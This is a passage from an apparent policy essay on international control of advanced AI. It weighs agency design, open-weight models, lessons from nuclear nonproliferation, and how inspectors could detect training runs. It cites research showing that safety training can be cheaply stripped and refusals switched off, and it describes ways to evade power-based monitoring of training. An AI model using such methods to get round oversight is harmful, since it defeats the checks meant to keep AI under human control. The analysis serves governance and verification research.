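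Caplan's 25% figure doesn't apply directly to an AI agency, because an agency that inspects data centres would leave the number of countries unchanged, each with its own army, courts and borders. It applies more closely to Andrea Miotti's plan for a single world AI facility. If that facility built something far more capable than any rival system, whoever controlled it might be able to command other governments without abolishing them. An agency that owns the technology is therefore more worth seizing than one that can only order others to stop.

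Having no international body is also risky, because a state or company that won a race to superintelligence might be able to impose its will on everyone without any treaty. The relevant question is whether an agency would make that outcome more likely than an unrestrained race would. Caplan's chapter, which is not mainly about AI, is not enough to settle that question.

International bodies have already caused smaller harms of this kind. Interpol's constitution forbids it to act in political cases, yet authoritarian governments have repeatedly used its wanted notices to pursue critics abroad. A mistaken global rule can also affect every country at once. In 1961 governments placed cannabis in the strictest category of the UN's main drug treaty, alongside heroin, as a substance with little medical value. Countries that wanted to study its medical uses had to work around the rule for 59 years,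 until governments voted 27 to 25 in December 2020 to remove cannabis from that category.

The same could happen with AI. An official who approves a disastrous training run will lose their job, but nobody will blame an official whose refusal delays a medicine that doesn't exist yet. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse too often. If the agency's decisions apply worldwide, no other country will be able to allow what the agency refused and show that the refusal was a mistake.

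### What it costs to limit an agency

Supporters of an international body usually answer these fears by proposing sensible limits on its power, but each limit makes the body less effective.

A narrow mandate would let the agency act only on, for example, training runs above a set amount of compute. It would have no authority to read anyone's messages or regulate chatbots. But training below the threshold can also be dangerous. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training with only ten examples, for less than $0.20, which is too little training for any compute threshold to cover. An agency that could lower its own threshold would cover more, but it would then set the limits of its own mandate. A compromise is to let the member states lower the threshold by a two-thirds vote, as the Montreal Protocol does with its phase-outs.

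Dividing powers would make the agency harder to seize. One body could inspect, another could decide whether to order a halt, and governments could keep control of chips and sanctions. Suppose a single body would approve 80% of justified halts and 20% of unjustified ones. If three such bodies judge independently and all have to agree, they would approve only 0.8% of unjustified halts, but also only 51% of justified ones, so nearly half of the dangerous runs would go ahead.

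Requiring two of the three bodies to agree would be better. They would then approve about 90% of justified halts and 10% of unjustified ones, which beats a single body on both counts. Dividing power therefore need not make decisions much less accurate, but it does slow them down, which matters if a training run takes only months. The figures also hold only if the three bodies make their mistakes independently. If one government influences all of them, or if they all rely on the same inspectors, they are more likely to make the same mistakes, and the advantage over a single body shrinks.

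An expiry clause would end the agency's powers after a fixed period unless states renewed them. This would keep a mistake from becoming permanent, but it would also give every state that can block renewal a chance to escape oversight. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions against North Korea, and the panel closed a month later, leaving the sanctions in force with fewer people checking them. A developer could also wait for the agency's powers to expire. Renewal by majority vote would reduce both problems, but the clause would then offer less protection against an agency that the majority likes.

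These drawbacks are smaller for some jobs than for others. A scientific panel needs few limits, because anyone who seized control of it would gain little power. For an agency that can halt training runs, a threshold that members can lower by vote and a two-out-of-three rule seem worth their drawbacks. It's doubtful that any of these limits would still restrain a single world laboratory after it had succeeded.

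### What poorer countries and researchers would lose

International control could also hurt people who pose little danger if it restricts open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the weights, which are the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the models. Many proposals to limit dangerous AI would restrict the release of the most capable open-weight models.

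Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that this would harm poorer countries. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, clusters of data centres that rent out computing power, and 30 of them have regions with the specialised processors AI needs. The United States and China together have 49 such regions, and the rest of the world has 52. A country without these processors can't train a large model, but it can download a smaller one that somebody else trained, adapt it to local languages and run it on ordinary servers. Without open weights, its hospitals and ministries would have to send their data to a foreign company.

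Gomes also thinks restriction can make people less safe, because some users would turn to smuggled chips, unapproved tools or providers in countries with weaker rules, where nobody checks what they do. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. This shows that determined buyers get round controls, but to judge whether the controls worked, one would need to know how many others gave up, which the case doesn't show.

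Safety researchers have a similar complaint. They need a model's weights to study how it arrives at an answer, because a chat window shows only the answer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) examined the internals of 13 open models and found in each a single pattern of activity that controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. Few people outside the companies could have done that work on closed models.

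Their finding depended on open weights, which also let anyone use it to switch refusals off easily. Gomes concedes that the benefits and dangers of open models are inseparable. He notes that users can also strip the safety training from a closed model if the company lets them adjust it, as Qi and colleagues did through OpenAI's own service. But a company can close an account or withdraw a model, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

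The losses to poorer countries and researchers seem to outweigh the gain from restricting models whose worst use is fraud or spam. They don't seem to outweigh the gain from restricting a model that could help an amateur start a pandemic, since poorer countries would suffer at least as much from the pandemic as richer ones. An agency could reduce the losses by paying for monitored access to restricted models, as the ozone fund paid for new refrigerators, and by giving vetted researchers supervised access to the weights. The agency would then decide who counts as a researcher, and someone could abuse that power too.

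Gomes wants an international body comparable to the IAEA, along with checks built into chips. His plan would leave the models open but put a means of control inside every advanced processor. People who fear an overly powerful agency may find this more alarming than a ban on publishing model weights.

### One agency or several

Whether international bodies would be too weak or too powerful depends partly on whether one body does everything. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of other international regimes to compare a single central body with a collection of overlapping ones, weighing six considerations.

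| Consideration | What it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | It carries more authority with governments and other institutions |
| Efficiency and participation | One body | States pay for and attend one set of meetings, which helps small countries most |
| Slowness and brittleness | Several | A central body is slow to create and change, and if it fails there is no other |
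| Breadth against depth | Several | Strict rules drive states away, and rules that everyone accepts tend to be weak |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | States can take an issue to the body that suits them, to evade a rule or escape a deadlock |
| Policy coordination | Depends on the design | One body can prevent contradictory rules, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate by themselves |

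The weapons talks fit the third and fourth rows well. The convention had 128 parties and a consensus rule, so it gained broad membership but only shallow commitments, and nobody managed to change the rule in thirteen years. The Montreal Protocol became both universal and strict, which seems to contradict the fourth row, but it began with weaker cuts, tightened them after states had joined, and dealt with one family of problems. Cihon, Maas and Kemp likewise think a well-designed central body could be beneficial if it covers a coherent set of issues, but they warn that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

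The fear of excessive power is also a reason to prefer several bodies, although it isn't one of the six. A country that the certifying agency treats unfairly could still appeal to a scientific panel that the agency doesn't control. But with several bodies, a developer could look for the most lenient one, and small countries couldn't afford to send experts to all of them.

It would make sense to centralise only what has to be the same everywhere. Scientific assessment benefits from a single panel, because if there were two rival panels, governments could each cite the one they preferred. A ban on AI help with biological weapons needs a common definition, but it could work without a body to share out computing power or one to collect incident reports.

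Forum shopping can also be a way to get stronger rules. Rich countries once moved intellectual property from a UN agency to the world trade talks because trade rules could be enforced with penalties. Løvold thinks states serious about autonomous weapons should now pursue a treaty outside the convention. They could start in the General Assembly, where 163 states have already voted for negotiations and no state has a veto. But the United States and Russia could still stay out of any treaty the others wrote.

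## How far does the comparison with nuclear weapons hold?

Governments have tried twice to bring nuclear technology under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed a UN authority that would own everything needed to make a bomb, and the Soviet Union refused. Between 1953 and 1970 governments built a weaker system, in which countries keep their own reactors but let inspectors check them, and nearly every country has joined it. People who compare AI with nuclear weapons draw on both attempts, often without saying which one they mean.

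### The plan that failed in 1946

David Lilienthal chaired the board of consultants that designed the first plan, and its physicist was Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the laboratory that built the bomb. In March 1946 the board recommended an Atomic Development Authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the important work on atomic energy. According to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, the consultants rejected inspection and policing as the main method of control, though the IAEA relies on them today. One reason, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, was that they thought an authority that only enforced rules would know too little to recognise new threats, so it had to do leading research itself.

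Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946 with one large change. The consultants had left out punishments to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Baruch wanted "immediate and certain" punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. In return, the United States would guarantee the elimination of its entire stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005).

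Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed similar measures in the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons before discussing how to make sure that everyone complied. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. On 31 December ten of the commission's twelve members approved Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

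Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it in those terms. But documents from Stalin's archive, summarised in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, suggest that Stalin would have turned down a fairer offer too. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but it put the inspectors within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. Forty years later Gromyko was "certain" that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and thought Stalin knew that Truman wouldn't give up his. This is one man's recollection, but it is consistent with what both governments did.

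This history is relevant to Dario Amodei's plan to widen the American lead in AI before negotiating limits with China. In 1946 the United States had the largest possible lead, a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union kept working on its own bomb until it tested one in 1949. China might react differently, but the precedent is not encouraging. It may be easier, however, to find a fair order of steps for limiting AI. A country either has the bomb or it doesn't, but two countries can lower a ceiling on training runs together in small steps, so neither has to disarm first.

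### Inspection in exchange for access

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had nuclear weapons, and a world monopoly was out of reach. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed a more modest plan to the General Assembly, in which governments would give some of their uranium to an international agency to share out for medicine, farming and electricity. He recommended the plan partly because it could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection, although the resulting agency now inspects reactors around the world.

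The United Nations approved the IAEA unanimously in October 1956, and it began work the next year. At first its safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, as Belfield points out. They became much more important with the NPT, which was signed on 1 July 1968 and came into force on 5 March 1970.

The NPT is a bargain between two classes of member. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and must sign an inspection agreement with the IAEA. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article III gives countries that want reactors a practical reason to let the inspectors in, because members may supply nuclear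 material to countries without the bomb only if safeguards cover it.

Most countries valued electricity more than the chance to build a bomb, especially if their neighbours were giving up the same chance or an ally with nuclear weapons protected them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered less to a government that badly wanted a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three now have nuclear weapons.

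Sharing civilian nuclear technology also spread the means to build weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. An AI agency that handed out chips or models in return for inspections would run the same risk.

### What the inspectors missed, and what they caught

Iraq belonged to the NPT and had IAEA inspectors on its territory, yet it ran a secret weapons programme through the 1980s. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones the agency was inspecting, according to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. The inspectors mainly checked that a country's declared nuclear material matched its accounts, and Iraq used plants it had never declared. Some governments had strong suspicions but didn't pass them on.

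Iraq's programme came to light in 1991 only because the country had invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed. The Security Council then gave inspectors access to any place or person in Iraq. *Arms Control & Verification* (IAEA Bulletin, 1997) reports that even with those powers, they needed more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites.

Governments changed the system afterwards. The IAEA's board confirmed that inspectors could demand to see undeclared sites, and it let them use more information from outside sources, including satellite images from member states. In May 1997 it adopted a model protocol that gives inspectors access to more buildings and lets them take environmental samples, which can reveal nuclear work nearby. The protocol is optional, but 138 countries had put it into effect by December 2021, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

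North Korea was the first test of the new approach. It had joined the NPT in December 1985, and the treaty gave it eighteen months to bring an inspection agreement into force. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) dates the agreement to April 1992, almost five years late. After inspectors arrived, their chemical analysis soon showed that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agency demanded a special inspection, North Korea refused, and the agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its programme under the inspectors' supervision.

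The freeze ended in December 2002. Over three days, North Korea cut the IAEA's seals and disrupted its surveillance equipment, then ordered the inspectors out, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Quits NPT, Says It Will Restart Nuclear Facilities*. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty on 10 January 2003, calling the agency "a servant and a spokesman for the US". It tested its first bomb in 2006.

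In the racing game's terms, the chance of detection (*p*) was too low in Iraq, where better inspections might have exposed the programme. The problem in North Korea was that the penalty (*F*) was too low. Inspectors had found the discrepancy there, but they could only report it, because enforcement is up to states.

The NPT also lets a member leave on three months' notice. If an AI treaty copied that clause, a government could give notice on the day its developers started a large training run and be free of the rules before the run finished.

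Inspection works best when a government wants to convince others that it is telling the truth. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991 and disclosed this in 1993. It opened its sites and records to inspectors, who found no sign that it had left anything out. The United States or China could similarly use an AI inspectorate to prove that it had slowed AI development.

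### "Something like an IAEA"

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI made the nuclear comparison prominent in AI policy on 22 May 2023, when they argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most capable systems. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the Pope supported the idea the same year. Simon Chesterman had already modelled an AI agency on the IAEA in a 2021 work included in Hatz's review, although Belfield dates the original proposal to mid-2023.

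The agency OpenAI proposed would have had more power than the IAEA. It could inspect systems, demand audits and "place restrictions on degrees of deployment and levels of security". The IAEA can't stop a country from building a reactor or tell it how many to run. An agency that decides how far a developer may release its product has some of the authority that Baruch wanted, so OpenAI's proposal partly resembles his earlier plan, although it takes its name from the IAEA.

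OpenAI also proposed that the agency cover only efforts above some threshold of capability or compute, and that individual countries decide questions such as what an AI may say. Its statement described the risks of systems available in 2023 as similar to those of other internet technologies. These limits are a sensible way to keep the agency's mandate narrow. They were also convenient for OpenAI, since the strict rules would apply to future systems and not to the ones it was already selling.

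Belfield's version is much more detailed and copies both halves of the nuclear system, with advanced chips in place of uranium. An international agency would do the IAEA's work, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" would do the NPT's by banning exports of advanced chips to uncertified countries.

In some ways, AI chips are better suited to international control than nuclear materials. Their supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one, where Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the goods that nuclear exporters control. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a country can't stockpile them and then ignore the agency, as it could with enriched uranium. The rules would affect few customers, because Belfield and his co-authors estimated that the chips covered make up less than 1% of all high-end chips.

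Membership is a bigger problem. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies without China, because China is angry about export controls and Western countries fear espionage. Both superpowers backed the NPT from the start. An agreement without China would be closer to the Western export restrictions of the Cold War, which the Soviet Union had no part in designing and no reason to support. Belfield replies that the United States already denies China the best chips, and that his scheme would at least offer China a way to get them. That is an improvement on the present policy, but China would still have to accept inspection by an agency that its rivals had designed.

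*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites the NPT and the IAEA as precedents for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs. The plan relies partly on chips that might block operations beyond a set number, or stop working when a licence ran out. Nuclear inspectors never had a comparable tool, since uranium can't be made to block its own enrichment. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that not all of the hardware is ready, and whether it could resist tampering is a technical question.

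### What researchers learn from the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that researchers mostly don't use the comparison as a blueprint, although critics often dismiss it because the technologies differ so much. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues do when they adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage would deter a state from trying to build superintelligence on its own.

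Others look for mistakes to avoid in nuclear history. Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. He concluded that even security as tight as the project's would not keep rival AI teams far behind, so a leading developer can't plan to leave safety work until the last moment.

The comparison also makes radical ideas easier to discuss. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951 serious politicians considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including handing the bomb over to an international authority. None of those plans succeeded, so this shows only that politicians can take such ideas seriously when a technology frightens them.

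Hatz is right that a comparison can be useful without being exact, but the warnings depend on similarity more than this defence suggests. The failure of the Baruch Plan, for example, is a warning about AI only if rivals today would react to an American lead roughly as Stalin did. The choice of works also favours a positive verdict, because Hatz included only those that draw on nuclear history for insights about AI, and most of the writers presumably thought the comparison was worth making. The review is a good guide to how researchers use the comparison, but it can't show how many would reject it.

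### Feature by feature

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI | Effect on international control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Easier now, harder later |
| Dual use | Power and weapons use different grades of uranium | One model can do both harmless and harmful work | Harder |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly companies | Merely different |
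| Agreement on the danger | Strong after Hiroshima | Experts disagree | Harder, but less than it seems |
| Copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the file can copy it | Much harder |
| Commercial value | High for reactors, none for bombs | High for the dangerous systems themselves | Harder to limit, easier to bargain over |
| Deterrence | Fear of retaliation discourages attack | Fear of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents | Harder |
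| Speed of change | Slow enough for rules to take decades | A new generation every year or two | Harder |

The first row changes over time because the compute needed for a dangerous model can fall, while physics fixes how much material a bomb needs. The IAEA treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one warhead, and it can use that figure for decades. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have to fall to about 10<sup>23</sup> within ten years to cover models with the same abilities. Many more developers can afford a run of that size.

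The most important difference is probably that an AI model can be copied. The spies who took American designs to Moscow saved Soviet scientists time, but the Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it.

Control of AI also has to work earlier than control of nuclear weapons. South Africa took its bombs apart, and inspectors destroyed what was left of Iraq's programme years after it began. They had time to learn from the earlier failure of controls there because Iraq hadn't finished its bomb. Nobody can recall an AI model that people have downloaded, so most of the control has to come before or during training, with good security afterwards.

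Nuclear technology also has both civilian and military uses, which made it difficult to govern, but inspectors could measure the difference. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. An AI model that helps chemists design medicines might also help them design poisons, and nobody can reliably tell whether it can by measuring its weights. Hatz reports that Hickey, who studied a 1987 missile treaty, suggested engineers should design permitted and forbidden AI systems to be easier to tell apart.

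AI's commercial value makes it harder to limit than nuclear weapons, but could make inspections easier to secure. No company lost customers when Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb, whereas a limit on frontier AI would stop developers from selling their next product. Governments may also want AI more than they ever wanted nuclear reactors, which would make access to AI a stronger incentive to accept inspections.

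The fact that companies rather than governments develop advanced AI weakens the comparison less than people often assume. A government can order a company to admit inspectors, and private companies already run many nuclear power plants under IAEA safeguards. But companies do lobby against inspections. Belfield notes that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry opposed inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared exposing its trade secrets.

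Several of the works Hatz reviewed stress that the world agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima but doesn't agree about the danger of AI. Agreement surely helps, but it was not enough in 1946, when both sides understood what the bomb could do. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only when the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a joint American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, which wouldn't require the two governments to agree about superintelligence.

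Deterrence restrained governments from using nuclear weapons in ways that treaties did not. A government that knows it will suffer devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack. The same threat can discourage a government from using AI as a weapon, and perhaps from training a particular system. But it can't stop a system that its developers don't control from attacking, because the developers wouldn't have chosen the attack.

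The features are not equally important, so the six-to-two count of rows against the comparison doesn't show how well it holds. If AI systems were as hard to copy as bombs, for example, the speed of change would matter much less, because a late agreement could still recover the dangerous systems.

### Three claims that people run together

The nuclear comparison can mean that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, that it needs international control as nuclear weapons did, or that the IAEA is the right model for that control. An argument for or against one of these claims may have little effect on the others. For example, Danko Nikolic thought in the FutureScape survey that nuclear weapons were far more dangerous than AI, but AI may still need international control even if he is right.

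Suppose a safety precaution would cost a country 10 and prevent an AI accident that would do damage worth 4 at home and 30 abroad. The country won't pay 10 to save itself 4, although the precaution would save the world 34. A common rule could help everyone here because most of the damage falls on other countries, and this holds even if a nuclear war would do damage worth 100,000. The ozone treaty rests on the same reasoning, and countries didn't have to believe that ozone-depleting chemicals were as dangerous as nuclear weapons to sign it.

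International control could also be unnecessary for a technology as dangerous as nuclear weapons, if racing to build it were so clearly ruinous that every government held back out of self-interest.

International control doesn't have to follow the IAEA model. States could certify each other's regulators, as they do in aviation, or agree on a single ban. Two governments could inspect each other without an agency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the missile treaty that Hickey studied. Objections to an "IAEA for AI" are often objections to one design. If inspectors can't track software as they track uranium, that is a good reason to track chips instead or choose a different kind of agreement. It would count against international control in general only if every other design failed for the same reason.

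Great danger still strengthens the case for control, because it makes even a small chance of preventing disaster worth large sacrifices. But it also makes choosing the wrong institution more harmful.

### Did nuclear control fail?

The comparison would do little to support international control of AI if the nuclear system failed, and there is some evidence that it did. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons. North Korea built them after breaking the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and leaving it. The world's stock of warheads rose from roughly 38,000 when the treaty came into force to about 70,000 in 1986. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that were subject to International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards, so they evidently did not trust inspection to keep Iran from building a bomb.

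Belfield replies that most assessments find the IAEA remarkably successful. He cites a paper by Maas and Villalobos, but it reviews proposals for AI institutions and isn't a study of nuclear inspection. Comparing the result with what people expected gives better evidence. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later only nine have them, and South Africa gave its weapons up. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) can't explain all of this, since American protection, high costs and lack of interest kept many countries from building a bomb. We also can't observe how many countries would have built one without the treaty.

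Controls on the spread of nuclear weapons can be valuable even if they only partly succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each country with nuclear weapons has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years would be about 22% with 25 such countries and about 9% with nine. A system that a few countries evaded could therefore still have removed more than half of the risk.

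The approach of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) transfers to AI only if the risk is spread fairly evenly among countries. The NPT mainly limits countries without nuclear weapons, and it doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same full inspections. An exact copy for AI would exempt the United States and China. Suppose those two each had a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and seven less advanced countries each had a 0.1% chance. Stopping all seven would lower the combined yearly risk from about 2.7% to 2%, leaving roughly three quarters of it. The NPT is a fairly good guide for limiting misuse, because every additional holder of a dangerous model adds to that risk, but a poor one for preventing loss of control, which is most likely to start with the leading developers.

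The nuclear agreements that did restrain the leading powers were mostly treaties between Washington and Moscow. Under the missile treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's bases and destroyed 2,692 missiles without involving the IAEA or any other international body. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating.

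## Could inspectors tell whether a country was keeping an AI agreement?

American and Soviet inspectors could check the 1987 missile treaty because missiles are large and can be counted. Emerj wrote in its article on the UN that AI has no equivalent, because AI projects don't need large infrastructure that would make them easy to detect, people can build parts of a system anywhere, and the software is too opaque to show whether it is harmful.

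The point about software is still true. The point about infrastructure was reasonable in 2019 and still holds for small models, but not for training the most capable ones. Inspectors could probably detect a training run for one of today's most capable models, but in a few years they would find it much harder to detect a run that produced an equally capable model.

### How large a training run is

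Take a training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, five times the threshold that Belfield described. A chip that does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second is about as fast as Nvidia's H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose they average 40% of full speed. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip does

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP

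and the developer needs about 145,000 chips. If each uses about 1.4 kW including cooling, the run needs some 200 MW.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, one of the largest AI data centres, had a capacity of 946 MW, enough for four such runs at once. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Its transmission lines would be visible even in public satellite images. If the owner buried the lines, satellites would detect the digging.

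### The same ability from fewer chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, after three years the developer needs only one twenty-seventh of the compute for the same ability, or about 5,400 chips and 7.5 MW of power.

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Their 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which means the compute needed falls by a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 each year.

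The range matters because satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed after three years | Power after three years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 25,000 | 35 MW | 5.1 years |
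| 3 times | 5,400 | 7.5 MW | 2.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 970 | 1.4 MW | 1.8 years |

Even these figures may make a secret project look easier to detect than it would be. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and the project could use fewer chips over a longer time. In the middle row, 1,800 chips could finish the run in 300 days on about 2.5 MW. The compute needed can also drop suddenly. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold by itself.

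A fixed threshold therefore becomes weaker every year. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, then after three years a developer could legally train a model that would take 1.35 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP with today's methods. To keep models at the level of ability the limit allows today, it would have to fall to about 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

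Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the limit whenever a model reaches a known score on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. This is better than a fixed limit, but each reduction would always come a little late, because someone has to train the more efficient model first. Inspectors would also have to find more sites, including smaller ones, as the limit fell.

### Following the chips

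*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six "layers" of verification. Three rely on technology in or near the chips and three on people. Other methods can support them, and the table combines the main ones.

| Method | What it can reveal | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Where chips went | Companies keep records, but no international body follows the chips |
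| Registers and inspections of data centres | How many chips a declared site holds | The methods exist, but not an international AI inspectorate |
| Satellite images and power data | Large sites that nobody declared | Yes, but they are unreliable below about 10 MW |
| Security features inside chips | What each chip has computed | Partly; using them to check a treaty is still research |
| Network taps and power sensors | Whether chips are doing the declared work | Still research |
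| Whistleblowers, interviews and spies | Anything that someone involved knows | Yes, with uncertain results |

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory used with them. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to keep working as thresholds fall, because inspectors would track every chip, even if a cheater needed only a few. But China is developing its own supply chain, so inspectors would need access to factories there too.

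Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably do better. But Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower figure is 18 times the 5,400 chips in the example.

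A hidden stock of chips shrinks as they wear out, but better algorithms can more than make up for that. If half the chips failed over three years while algorithms became 27 times as efficient, the remaining half could do more than 13 times as much work as the full stock could at the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres, which looks difficult. That seems right, but it makes the initial count of chips very important.

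### Finding out what the chips are doing

A registered data centre can serve customers during the day and secretly train a banned model at night. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to check for this. Chips could keep tamper-proof records of their work, or a device on the cables between them could check for traffic that doesn't match what the operator declared. Inspectors could also rerun part of the declared work on a computer that both sides trust. If they got the same result, and the declared work accounted for all the electricity the site had used, then little computing could have gone to a secret project.

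Power use can reveal training more directly. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving a model to customers doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that detects the rhythm in readings from a meter outside the operator's control. In simulations where the operator didn't try to disguise training, the program recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

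They also tried eight ways of hiding training. The only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the program still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small-scale tests, this method also took 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model.

If real meters did this well, they would catch far more than half of cheats, which is the share needed to keep restraint stable when the penalty is 2. But Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of this kind, and other machines with a regular cycle can cause false alarms. A meter is also useless at a site that inspectors don't know about.

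Whistleblowers can expose a hidden site without any new technology. Baker and colleagues say that how well this works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A project with 145,000 chips involves builders, electricians, suppliers and engineers, and one of them may talk. A government could staff a project of 5,000 chips with far fewer people and choose them more carefully.

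Inspectors can combine imperfect methods. Two methods that each detect 60% of cheating countries would together detect 84% if they failed independently. But if each also wrongly flagged 5% of honest countries, together they would wrongly flag almost 10%. It is also doubtful that the methods would fail independently when a government is cheating, because the same security service can hide the building, falsify the records and intimidate the staff.

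An agreement can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so inspectors don't always need to see one themselves. Other governments learned a good deal from North Korea's refusal of a special inspection, even though it kept inspectors from the evidence.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in verification, but that cheating countries will probably be able to get around the technical layers of verification until research makes substantial progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that checks that withstand highly capable AI may be very hard to build. A cheating country could use such AI to look for weaknesses in the inspectors' equipment.

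### A draft treaty

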